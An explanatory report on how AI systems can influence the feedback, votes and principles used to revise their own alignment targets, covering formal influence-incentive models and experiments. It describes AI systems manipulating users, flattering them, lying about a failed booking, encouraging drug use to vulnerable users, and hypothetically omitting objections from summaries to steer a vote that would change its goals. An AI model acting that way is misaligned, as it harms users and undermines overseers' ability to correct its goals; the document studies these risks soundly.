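# AI systems influencing the processes meant to revise their own alignment targets

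## What does it mean for an AI system to influence the revision of its own goals?

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to act in line with what people want or value. This definition doesn't specify which people, which values, or as of when. A developer answers those questions by choosing an alignment target, which is the set of preferences, principles or values, or the outcome of some procedure, that the developer tries to align the system with. Some developers intend to revise the target over time, using feedback, surveys or votes from the people the system serves. Those people also ask the system for advice, read what it selects for them, and sometimes answer questions it has worded, so it may already have influenced their views by the time they are asked what the target should be. If that influence is large enough to change the target, the system has influenced the revision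 of its own goals. This can happen even if nobody intends it and the system has no aim of changing the target.

### How a target gets into a system

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) defines an alignment target as a data structure that a developer can turn into an objective and then approximately optimise in training. The target therefore has to be turned into something that can produce a score, such as a reward function, which is a rule that scores outcomes or behaviour. Training pushes the system towards whatever scores highly. A policy is the system's rule for choosing an action in each situation. For example, a chatbot's policy determines its reply to a given conversation.

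The best-known way to connect these pieces to human opinion is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People, usually paid raters, compare several answers to the same request and mark the better ones. A second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to score any answer. An algorithm then adjusts the policy so that its answers score higher. In effect, the target is what the raters preferred when they made the comparisons.

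Developers can also write the target down. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, uses a method called Constitutional AI. According to Fortune (2026), the model criticises and revises its own responses against written principles during training.

### Fixed targets and open ones

A developer can choose a target once and leave it alone. The attraction is that nothing users come to believe afterwards can move it. The system could persuade every one of them of something false and the target would stay where it was. (The users would still be wrong, of course. A fixed target stops influence from reaching the goals and does nothing to stop the influence.)

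If an AI system's goals stay fixed, so do any mistakes in them. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, complained that everyone proposed a few great moral principles to program into an AI without providing for those principles being wrong. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example of the ancient Greeks, who might have told a superintelligence to optimise for glorious deaths in battle. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a smaller case, in which Charlie uses a therapy chatbot whose training rewards it according to the preferences he had at the outset. If he endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought then, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he was bound to question them later. This is a case of lock-in, in which a set of values or beliefs persists because the means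 of correcting it no longer work.

Fixed targets can also become outdated even if no one made a mistake in setting them. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2025) uses transparency as an example. At training time, transparency means giving clear explanations. Later, the system becomes able to give clear, convincing explanations that do not reflect its internal processing, so "transparency" could mean either explaining clearly or explaining accurately. A target set before this change doesn't specify which meaning applies.

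The process-based conception defines the target as whatever a specified procedure of feedback, reflection or deliberation yields, and keeps it open to revision. In Yudkowsky's early and extreme version, the AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wished to be, and act on the points where those wishes agree. Recent proposals are more modest. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) argues for periodically collecting preferences from affected populations, for instance by voting, and updating model behaviour to match. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 articles and defined value alignment itself as an ongoing process between humans and machines.

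An alignment target that is open to revision can correct errors because it takes in new information about what people think, but someone can also tamper with the target through that same input. This creates a tension between two demands that Klingefjord and colleagues make: large groups should want to update the target over time, and they should be able to protect it from manipulation.

Klingefjord and colleagues consider the threat of a resourceful third party, who might bribe the raters or try to influence the political climate. A less familiar possibility is that the AI system itself could influence the process, since it talks with many of the people whose values the process collects.

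Agreeing on a fair procedure does not remove the difficulty. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, grants that a fair process is more plausible than a single correct list of values, but objects that it replaces the problem of finding the right values with the problem of defining a fair process. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, distinguishes whose interests count from what those people can observe and verify about the system. Progress on one does not guarantee progress on the other, so a perfectly representative panel can still be badly informed.

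Spizzirri, who favours open targets, concedes that someone might manipulate the process. He thinks the risk is worth taking because the process stays observable, just as developmental psychologists can watch a child's moral development go wrong and intervene. The analogy is weaker than it looks because children don't usually shape the views of the psychologists who assess them, whereas an AI system may shape the views of its observers if they also use it.

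### The circle, and one example of it

A hypothetical assistant gives everyday advice to millions of people. Its developer trains it on a page of written principles and revises the page each year by putting amendments to a panel of 100 users. In the first year, one principle is to give a recommendation on a personal decision when the user asks for one.

1. The target shapes the system. Training on the principles yields an assistant that, on request, tells people whether to take the job or end the relationship.
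2. The system acts on people. Over the year, millions of users ask and get clear, confident recommendations.
3. People's views change. Some find the recommendations useful, some merely get used to them, and some lose the habit of talking such things over with friends.
4. Those views revise the target. The panel votes on an amendment under which the assistant would recommend a course of action whether or not the user had asked. The amendment passes, and the developer trains the next version on the new text.

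The next version recommends more freely and influences people for another year. The panel uses about the simplest rule available, which is to make people's current values the target. *ProgressGym* (2024), a project on keeping models aligned with changing human values, uses the same rule as one of its starting points and notes that human and AI values influence each other.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of the 100 panel members would have backed the amendment at the start of the year and 60 back it at the end. Suppose also that support would have risen to 45 without the assistant. That 45 is the no-AI baseline, meaning how people's views would have developed without the system. The assistant then accounts for a net 15 votes. This is well short of capture of the revision process, in which the process mostly returns views that the system itself produced, since on the simplest reading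 three quarters of the supporters would have backed the amendment anyway. But the assistant still decided the outcome, because the amendment passes with 60 votes and would have failed with 45.

Parts of this arrangement already exist. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for Claude. The document plays a crucial role in training, and its list of authors includes "several Claude models". Anthropic intends to keep revising it, and *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* proposes that Anthropic commit to always at least asking the latest Claude Opus model about any changes. A model that helps write the text used to train its successors can influence their goals directly, without first influencing the public.

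Yudkowsky had noticed a general form of the problem in 2004. His procedure was supposed to predict what people would later value, but its output would be one of the main influences on that future. He was still working out how to avoid an infinite recursion.

### Three routes of influence

The assistant could have gained its 15 votes by persuading panel members in conversation. For example, a panel member might ask whether AI systems should volunteer advice, and the assistant might argue that they should. This route is the easiest to picture and probably the easiest to audit, because the transcript contains the argument.

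It could also have gained them by choosing which articles and posts people see. An assistant can move opinion this way without arguing for anything, for instance by showing many stories in which blunt advice turned out well. Every story may be true, and because the slant exists only across the whole set, no single session would reveal it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which altering people's feeds shifted the emotions they expressed, with no persuasive content involved. Expressing an emotion is different from holding a considered view about a principle, so the experiment is better evidence that this kind of influence exists than that it is strong.

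The remaining route is the framing of questions and summaries. Suppose the developer has the assistant draft the ballot question and condense ten thousand user comments for the panel. Decades of research on judgement, which Kanwal and Tran review, suggest that the framing can affect people's choices. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent mortality rate. Kanwal and Tran conclude that asking people for their preferences itself influences how those preferences form. Klingefjord and colleagues had a chatbot interview 500 Americans about their values, and participants reported leaving with a better idea of what was important to them. That may well be real clarification, but it also means that an interview conducted by a language model changed how participants saw their own values.

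Unlike persuasion and selection, framing can act during the vote itself, so it can influence a panel member who has never used the assistant.

### Three causes

The route does not reveal the cause. Suppose the assistant's summary of user comments leaves out most of the objections to the amendment.

One explanation is that the model shortens documents by dropping rare points, and the objections were rare. In that case, the influence is a side effect that nobody wanted and no part of training rewarded. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that language models often unintentionally influence the opinions of the people they assist.

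Another is that training scored the model on how satisfied panels were afterwards, and panels that saw less disagreement reported more satisfaction. Leaving out objections would then have raised the model's score, and training would have strengthened the habit even if the model had no representation of the amendment or the vote. In this case training has created an incentive, and Carroll and colleagues use a formal model to argue that several standard training methods do this.

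The last possibility is that the model omits the objections deliberately, because it predicts that they would swing the vote towards a principle that conflicts with its current goals. Yudkowsky gave the standard argument for expecting such behaviour. An agent that maximises a constant utility function (a fixed numerical ranking of outcomes) will not let anyone tamper with that function, because changing it would lead to outcomes that rank worse under the current one. The argument applies to agents that have stable goals of this kind, and whether trained assistants have them is an empirical question.

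The summaries could be identical in all three cases, but each case calls for a different response. If the behaviour is a side effect, a developer who finds it can correct it. If training creates an incentive for it, it will tend to return in some other form for as long as that training continues. If the system is pursuing an aim, it may adapt to the audit.

### Why accurate measurement does not solve the problem

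Better polling methods, such as larger panels, neutral wording and secret ballots, help with framing, where part of the problem is a gap between what people think and what the process records. They do little about persuasion and selection, which change what people think. Sixty panel members sincerely favour the amendment, so even a perfect survey would report 60.

In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice, who has health problems, asks her assistant to refuse any future requests she makes for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about health produces more of it than continually encouraging good habits. She ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it. Her satisfaction is real and she reports it truthfully, so the measurement is accurate, but the Alice who made the original request might have found the outcome horrifying.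 Kanwal and Tran conclude more generally that if alignment means only satisfying the preferences people express, it cannot distinguish a system that respects their agency from one that gets them to comply by shaping what they want.

The data used to revise an AI system's goals may not be statistically independent of the system. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) notes that people, unlike atoms, react to the conclusions others draw from observing them, which can undermine those conclusions. Qiu and colleagues argue that developers wrongly treat preference data as a source of truth unaffected by the model, while users treat the model as an objective third party and ignore what it has learned from them. Each side then counts its own opinion again when the other repeats it. In Qiu and colleagues' mathematical model, enough mutual trust makes a false belief permanent.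 Großmann calls the underlying effect "performative target shift", meaning that the system's actions change the preferences and values people will later use to judge it.

To separate the 15 votes due to the assistant from the rest, the developer would need the no-AI baseline, which no survey of the panel contains. Researchers might estimate it from people who do not use the assistant, but such people become scarcer as the assistant spreads, and they may differ from users in other ways. Even a perfect estimate would show only how far the assistant moved the panel, and the developer would still have to decide whether those 15 votes should count. Some of the 15 people may have tried the recommendations and learned that they prefer them. Schools and public health campaigns change preferences on purpose, as Kanwal and Tran point out, and many people regard that as legitimate. The decision depends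 on which changes in people's values deserve authority, and asking the panel would not settle that, because its members would answer using the values in question.

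## Why can training reward a system for changing what people want?

If a system's score depends on how people react to it, the system can raise its score by doing things people already like or by changing people so that they like what it does. The usual mathematical models of training leave out the second option because they treat what people want as fixed. Carroll and colleagues built a model without that assumption and used it to work out when changing people is the best strategy.

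### Adding the person to the model

The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical description of an agent making a series of choices. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the agent can take, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function that scores each step. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total score over some number of steps, called the horizon.

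The Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP) of Carroll and colleagues has five parts:

- S, the states of the outside world.
- Θ, the cognitive states the person can be in. A cognitive state θ includes anything that affects how the person evaluates what happens, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- A, the actions open to the system.
- T, a transition rule that gives the probability of the next world state and the next cognitive state together, given the current ones and the system's action.
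- R_θ, one reward function for each θ, which gives the score that a person in that cognitive state would assign to any step.

The system's action now affects what the person wants next. The same step can also receive different scores depending on which of the person's cognitive states is used to evaluate it. The model has no rule for choosing among these scores, so a developer has to add one. Most of what follows describes what happens under different rules.

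Carroll and colleagues argue that even if a person's mind is treated as part of the world state, with a single reward function, someone still has to decide which cognitive state to use for scoring. This setup may appeal to readers who know reinforcement learning, because it seems to make the extra machinery unnecessary. The most natural way to read it is that each moment is scored by the person's preferences at that moment. That is a substantive choice, and it has bad consequences in the paper's main example.

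### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Bob uses a system that can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing at each step. He becomes or remains a conspiracy theorist if it shows them, and returns to or stays in his natural state if it does nothing.

Bob scores being shown conspiracy theories at −100 in his natural state and at +100 once influenced. The scores for doing nothing, +10 from natural Bob and −100 from influenced Bob, come from a mathematically identical example in the paper's appendix.

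If each step is scored by Bob's preferences at the start of that step, the first exposure loses 100 points because Bob still dislikes it, and every later exposure gains 100.

| Horizon | Always influence | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | −100 + 100 = 0 | 20 |
| 3 steps | −100 + 200 = 100 | 30 |
| 10 steps | −100 + 900 = 800 | 100 |

With a horizon of H steps, constant influence scores 100H − 200 and doing nothing scores 10H, so influence scores higher when H is at least 3. Delaying the first exposure or stopping early lowers the total. The best policy is therefore to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist immediately and keep him that way.

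Natural Bob would want the system never to do this, even if he had already become a conspiracy theorist, while Influenced Bob would want it always to. No policy is best according to both, which Carroll and colleagues call normative ambiguity.

One could argue that the system should influence Bob because, if the numbers are right, his later enjoyment outweighs his initial displeasure. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes we can add up a person's scores over time, and that a point from natural Bob is worth the same as a point from influenced Bob. They also consider whether natural Bob should give exposure a much lower score if he objects to it so strongly. But influenced Bob could then raise his own score in response, and the two would keep raising and lowering their scores forever. This doesn't prove that maximising the total is wrong, but anyone who wants to do so needs an argument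 that the two scales match.

An example in the appendix with the same numbers as Bob's makes the problem harder. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. She scores a nudge at −100 while tired and at +100 once energised. Many people who object to what happens to Bob would be happy for the trainer to nudge Diana, but no rule based only on the numbers can forbid one and allow the other.

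### What counts as an influence incentive

Carroll and colleagues measure influence against the no-AI baseline, which they represent with an inaction policy that does nothing at every step. Under this policy, each path the person's cognitive state could take has some probability. A system's policy influences the person if it changes any of those probabilities.

A training objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is best under that objective influences the person. When the objective uses Bob's current preferences for scoring, it creates an influence incentive at a horizon of three steps but not at two.

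This definition is broad enough to include side effects. Carroll and colleagues give the example of an objective that rewards acting as randomly as possible, which creates an influence incentive if random behaviour happens to change people's preferences. The influence also doesn't have to be harmful. Someone who has just eaten breakfast no longer wants the assistant to serve breakfast, and depending on how a developer measures preferences, that change could count as influence. Carroll and colleagues doubt that it should, but leave the question open.

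Under this definition, there is no influence incentive if even one of the best policies does not influence people. Training could still arrive at another, equally good policy that does.

### Scoring by current preferences

Recommender systems trained with reinforcement learning usually count engagement, such as clicks, as reward. A click reflects what the user wants when clicking, so these systems come close to maximising the total score when each moment is scored by the user's preferences at that moment. This objective gives the bad result for Bob.

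Training can reward influence even when every version of the person agrees about what the system should do. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a person starts in a state where doing nothing scores 5 and influence scores 0. Influence moves the person to a state where doing nothing scores 25 and influence scores 20. Both versions of the person prefer that the system do nothing. But over three steps, doing nothing throughout scores 15, whereas influencing twice and then doing nothing scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The influenced person gives higher scores to everything, so influencing the person raises the total even though both versions oppose it.

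### Scoring by final preferences

Scoring by final preferences is attractive because people often judge things better in hindsight. But if the system has influenced them along the way, it has partly shaped that hindsight. In Bob's case, a single step of influence makes him a conspiracy theorist, and he then scores that step at +100. He would have scored it at +10 had the system done nothing. Under current preferences, influence needed three steps to score higher than doing nothing. Here it needs only one, because Bob's original preferences, which opposed the influence, are never used for scoring.

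Carroll and colleagues compare this objective to standard RLHF for language models. A rater reads a whole answer before judging it, so the answer has already affected the rater by the time they judge it. An answer could therefore win the comparison by flattering the rater, sounding authoritative or leaving out inconvenient information, rather than by being better.

The comparison requires treating each token (a word or part of a word) as a separate step and assuming that each rater starts every answer in the same frame of mind. If each complete reply counts as a single step instead, the same training looks more like an objective with a horizon of one step. The model therefore matches real methods only loosely, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge.

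### Scoring by initial preferences

A developer might hope to avoid this problem by recording what people want at the start and always scoring the system against that record. Changing people's minds later would then earn the system no direct reward. Carroll and colleagues think this resembles learning a reward model once and then training a system against it over long interactions.

If Bob starts in his natural state, this works well, and the best policy is to leave him alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer records his preferences, the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories and, if he drifts back to his natural state, to influence him again regardless of what he now wants. This is lock-in, as with Charlie's therapy chatbot, except that here the system also reverses a change of mind.

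Satisfying someone's initial preferences as fully as possible can require changing them. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. His initial preferences give a high score to being a poet, so the best policy under them is to push him into poetry and keep him there. The assistant gets no reward for changing his preferences, but living as a poet makes him dislike it, and his new preferences score his life at −10 per step.

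Changing what a person wants can also be a way to achieve what they originally wanted. Carroll and colleagues describe a man who drinks one unit of water a day, wants to drink two, and always falls one unit short of what he aims for. An assistant can make him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three, so that he ends up drinking two. By his original standard, this outcome gets a perfect score of 0, up from −1. By his new standard, it scores −5, because he is still one unit short and is now worried as well. They admit that the example is implausible, but it shows that a system can satisfy a person's recorded preference by giving them a different one.

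A system scored by current preferences would have left Derek alone, and one scored by initial preferences leaves natural Bob alone, so each objective handles the case where the other fails. Carroll and colleagues also compare the two objectives in a version of the cooperative cooking game Overcooked in which players come to enjoy whatever task they do. Suppose a player enjoys only delivering soups. Each soup takes three onions and one plate, so a player who loved handling onions could get more enjoyment. If the robot partner is scored by current preferences, it has an incentive to block the plates until the player gives up and starts carrying onions. If it is scored by initial preferences, it has an incentive to stop the player from ever picking up an onion, even when using onions would help win the game, in case the player comes to like it.

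Carroll and colleagues examine five more objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable policy.

### Why asking people again may not help

The obvious remedy for lock-in is to ask people again from time to time and retrain on their new answers. Process-based alignment does this on a larger scale, so it matters whether the simple version works.

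Suppose Bob is a conspiracy theorist when the developer first records his preferences. The developer trains the system, which keeps showing him conspiracy theories. When the developer asks Bob a year later what he wants, he sincerely answers that he wants more of them. The retrained system has the same objective as before, and Bob will probably give the same answer in the next survey.

Occasional changes of mind do little to reveal the system's influence. Suppose, for illustration, that Bob has a 1% chance at each step of returning to his natural state, and that the system influences him again at the next step. A survey at a random moment would then find him influenced about 99 times in 100. Two surveys would usually match, and the developer might take this as evidence that Bob's preferences are stable and well measured, even though the system is keeping them stable.

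Carroll and colleagues claim only that retraining may not be enough, and this seems right. Retraining can work if something else changes Bob's mind between surveys and the system doesn't undo the change. In this model, switching the system off for one step before surveying him would also work, because Bob returns to his natural state as soon as the system does nothing. Real people may not go back so quickly, or at all. A user who has spent a year getting used to an assistant's advice might still hold the same views after a month without it.

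### Longer and shorter horizons

If influence increases reward only after three steps, as in Bob's case, a developer could try a simpler fix and train the system to consider only one or two. Some earlier researchers recommended such short horizons to avoid influence incentives, while others found examples in which a one-step horizon creates these incentives or a longer one removes them. Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by separating three effects of a longer horizon.

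A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. A system whose training episodes last five steps can never, during training, teach someone a complicated idea that takes ten steps or carry out a manipulation that takes ten steps. Shortening the horizon to prevent manipulation therefore also makes the system less useful.

A longer horizon also gives influence more time to make up for an initial loss. Bob's first exposure loses 100 points but gains 100 at every later step. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result, their Theorem 1, for a world with finitely many states and no randomness. The person in it has exactly two possible cognitive states, moves from the original one to the other only if the system takes a particular action, and can never move back. Suppose that after the move some policy earns a higher long-run average score per step than any policy could earn without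 it. Then, if current preferences determine the score and the horizon is long enough, every best policy causes the move.

The proof works because getting the person to change loses a fixed amount of reward, while the advantage afterwards grows with every step. However small the advantage per step, the total eventually exceeds the loss. The theorem doesn't quite cover Bob's case, since doing nothing brings him back, but the same arithmetic applies. Influence earns 90H − 200 more points than doing nothing, which becomes positive at the third step.

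Carroll and colleagues describe the theorem's conditions as weak. That is fair for the condition on scores, because any lasting advantage is enough. The setting is more restrictive, since real people have more than two possible cognitive states and can often change back. The theorem also does not cover influence that leads people to give lower scores in the long run.

A longer horizon can help with that kind of influence because it can bring delayed losses into the total. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a recommender that can show a user either ordinary news or clickbait. Clickbait scores higher at first, but it leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations, and later scores fall. With a horizon of one step, clickbait is always the best choice for a user who isn't yet disillusioned, because the later drop in scores isn't counted. With a longer horizon, the loss outweighs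 the gain and the best policy shows news, except perhaps at the last step, when there are no later scores to lower. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube successfully explored longer horizons, partly to reduce clickbait.

Using the shortest possible horizon doesn't remove all incentives to influence people, and it creates the incentive for clickbait. Lengthening the horizon doesn't always solve the problem either. Carroll and colleagues describe a hypothetical recommender for which a longer horizon makes clickbait a losing strategy but gives the system enough time to learn that making users addicted increases its reward.

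Even for a single kind of influence, there may be no clean threshold horizon above which influence is always the best policy. In one constructed example, influence loses 10 points at each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually becoming negative, while doing nothing earns 1 point per step. Influence is the best policy only at horizons from 6 to 15 steps. A developer who tested the system at horizons of 5 and 20 would find no problem.

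It can also be hard to tell what a system's horizon is. Carroll and colleagues discuss YouTube's 2016 recommender, which chose one video at a time, as a short-horizon system would, but chose the one with the highest predicted watch time for the whole session. That prediction depends on the recommender's own later choices. Each time the developer retrains on data from the latest version, the predictions reflect the latest policy, and choosing the video with the best prediction improves the policy further. If the predictions are accurate enough, repeating this leads to the same policy that long-horizon training would find. Real recommenders only approximate this, because user behaviour keeps changing and platforms filter and reorder the results. Still, retraining meant to keep a system in line with people's current wishes can also give a nominally one-step system the incentives of a much longer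 horizon.

### How much the model can show

Carroll and colleagues assume that we know every cognitive state a person could reach and how the system's actions lead from one to another. Nobody knows this in practice, but they argue that the assumption strengthens their conclusion, because choosing between objectives remains difficult even with perfect knowledge. Their argument is convincing on the question of which preferences should count, but less helpful for predicting what a real system will do, because that depends on how people respond to influence.

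Carroll and colleagues assume that a "do nothing" action exists, but a recommender has to show something. In their clickbait example, they treat showing news as doing nothing because a simple recommender based on upvotes would do that by default, and they admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. Kanwal and Tran, who also measure preference change against a reference policy, add that the appropriate reference depends on cultural and developmental context. A different baseline can change whether a system counts as having influenced anyone. Carroll and colleagues suggest being especially cautious about influence where doing nothing is hard to define.

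The examples are tiny and use hand-chosen scores. They serve their main purpose of showing that an objective can fail, since one counterexample is enough for that, but they don't show how often objectives fail in practice. The model also can't directly express meta-preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have or how they should change. Bob can give a low score to seeing conspiracy theories, but he can't separately score becoming a person who enjoys them.

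Most of the analysis concerns one person, but a reward model usually combines feedback from many people at different times. To match real methods to their objectives, Carroll and colleagues assume, among other things, that the system can infer a person's cognitive state from what it observes, and that people in the same cognitive state respond to influence in the same way. Without these assumptions, the learned reward is a mixture of different people's views at different moments. They expect such a mixture to create incentives to influence people too, but they argue this only informally. They also think the model could be adapted to a society, with θ representing a group's combined preferences, which would bring it closer to a public vote on an AI system's principles.

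An influence incentive is a property of the best policies, and training doesn't always find them. To learn the best strategy with Bob, a system would have to try the first exposure, lose 100 points, and continue long enough to discover that later exposures bring reward. Carroll and colleagues therefore claim only that existing techniques may reward influence, not that trained systems exert it. They regard clickbait and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) as consistent with their model, and leave open whether today's recommenders have discovered harmful strategies that take longer to produce reward.

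## Do systems trained on human feedback learn to shape that feedback?

In simulations, AI systems readily learn to shape the feedback they are trained on. Recommenders have learned to change what simulated users want, and chatbots have learned to flatter and deceive simulated users who reward it. The evidence from real users is less clear. OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update because it flattered people, and a study of Claude conversations found that people gave higher ratings to conversations that put their judgement at risk.

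Most of the evidence so far concerns systems gaming their ratings. A chatbot that flatters someone to get a good rating, for example, has gamed the rating without necessarily changing what that person values.

### Recommenders that change their audience

The earlier experiments used recommender systems. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) consider a news recommender whose score depends on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by getting better at predicting or by making its audience more predictable. A recommender that learns only from the next click should ignore the second option, because the benefit comes later. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden because it exists but doesn't affect what the system learns. They wanted to know whether a change in the training method could make the system respond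 to it.

In one test, an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. The researchers trained agents to maximize only the current round's reward, and with ordinary training the agents nearly always defected, as expected. The researchers then added population-based training, a tuning method that runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many agents then cooperated. The reward was the same, but learners that happened to cooperate did better over several rounds, so the tuning method copied them.

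Q-learning, a standard technique that estimates the value of each action, also produced persistent cooperation in three of five runs without a tuning step, so the effect is not specific to one tuning method. An agent that usually repeats its last move tends to cooperate just after it has cooperated. Rewards are higher then, so the agent can overestimate the value of cooperation.

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender. Showing an article to one type of user always increases that type's interest in the topic, and users return more or less often depending on how much the top article interests them. Tuning the recommender with population-based training made it accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further and the mix of users change faster. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Less accurate ones caused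 less drift with population-based training than without it, so a test on a weak system could miss the problem.

The researchers programmed these users to change, so the experiment doesn't measure how easily real readers change. It's more useful as a warning that a developer who adopts a better tuning tool without changing the objective could end up with a system that exploits its influence on people. As a fix, the researchers proposed rotating learners between copies of the environment so that none would benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the small tests but failed in the news recommender.

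Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, studied recommenders designed to plan ahead. Each simulated user's preference is a direction on a circle, and all users start near 130 degrees. Users choose less randomly in some other parts of the circle, so a recommender can get more engagement by moving them there. Users drift towards preferences that they expect their feed to satisfy, a rule the researchers adapted from economics.

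One recommender learned to maximise immediate engagement and another to maximise engagement over the whole interaction. The researchers scored the recommended items by the users' preferences at the time, by their starting preferences, and by the preferences they would have developed with a random feed. The random feed approximates a baseline without AI.

| Recommender | Engagement at the time | Value by starting preferences | Value by random-feed preferences |
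|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-term one, but its recommendations had about zero value when judged by the users' starting preferences. A developer who looked only at engagement would choose the long-term recommender. The short-term recommender pulled users in the same direction, though less strongly.

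The penalised recommender's objective added the other two scores to engagement, so its good results on them are unsurprising. The researchers call the loss of engagement slight, but engagement was about 30% lower than with the unpenalised long-term version, a loss that a company might not accept. They also say that they chose a set-up in which the long-term recommender would act on its incentive, and that not every real setting will be like this.

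### Chatbots trained on simulated thumbs-up

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran a similar experiment with chatbots. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. In each round the chatbot replied to simulated users, a second language model decided how those users would rate the replies, and the researchers trained the chatbot on the best and worst rated conversations. They created 128,000 opening situations in four settings:

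- In therapy conversations, the user wants to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and likes being encouraged. The chatbot learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence.
- In booking conversations, the chatbot's booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to talk the user out of the trip, or to carry on as though it hadn't tried to book yet.
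- In advice conversations, the user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Users who go ahead have a good experience and may then rate the chatbot's later replies more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead.
- In political conversations, the chatbot learned to agree strongly with the user's opinion, however extreme.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training, although the original model had almost always behaved well in settings other than advice. Harmful behaviour also rose significantly when the researchers repeated the training with Gemma-2 models, including one more than three times as large as the original.

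Only the advice setting resembles the formal account of influence incentives, in which a system changes a person and then benefits from the changed person's ratings. The therapy and political chatbots mostly give users what they already want, and the booking chatbot hides a failure from them. Williams and colleagues also call the advice setting unrealistic, because harmful choices in it reliably turn out well for the user in the short term. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that chatbots learn to game ratings than that they learn to change what people value.

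Real therapy users would not all reward bad advice, so the researchers also varied the share who did. The chatbot saw a short description of each user, which might suggest that the person was gullible or made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful replies, the chatbot learned to recognise and encourage those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The effect persisted when the descriptions did not mark those users as gullible.

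This would be hard for a revision process to detect. A panel of 100 users drawn at random from such a population would contain two vulnerable users on average, and about 13% of panels would contain none. Nearly everyone on the panel could truthfully report that the chatbot behaves well.

The researchers tried two remedies. Mixing ordinary safety training into every round had little effect, even when it made up 75% of the data. Having another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions they tried worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to discourage users from travelling instead, which is harder to recognise as misconduct. In the therapy and political settings, GPT-4o-mini removed much of the harmful material, but the chatbot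 still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline conversations that remained.

Published tests for sycophancy and toxicity gave little warning. The trained chatbots often scored no worse than the original model, and when 2% of users were vulnerable, there was no difference in scores. Adding safety data improved the therapy chatbot's scores without fixing its behaviour. A general test is unlikely to include anything like the vulnerable users' conversations, because they are such a specific trigger.

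Williams and colleagues also had one therapy chatbot write out its reasoning before it replied. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often it openly considered manipulating them for their own benefit. A language model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reaches its answer, and the researchers draw no firm conclusion about whether the chatbot intended to manipulate people.

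Williams and colleagues used simulated users rather than real people, but they argue that their results matter as long as a small minority of real users would reward harmful replies. That seems plausible given how easily the chatbots found such a minority. They also cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues, in which RLHF led models to mislead real human evaluators about factual and coding questions. Neither study shows a chatbot making a sustained effort to influence people over a long period. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps, but the training was too unstable to produce noticeably more harm than one or two steps did.

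### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI published two accounts of GPT‑4o's sycophancy, which describe the role of user ratings differently. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. It mentions thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings only as one of the things OpenAI generally uses to teach its models. The second, published on 2 May, adds that the GPT‑4o update had introduced a new reward signal based on those ratings. OpenAI says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the sycophancy.

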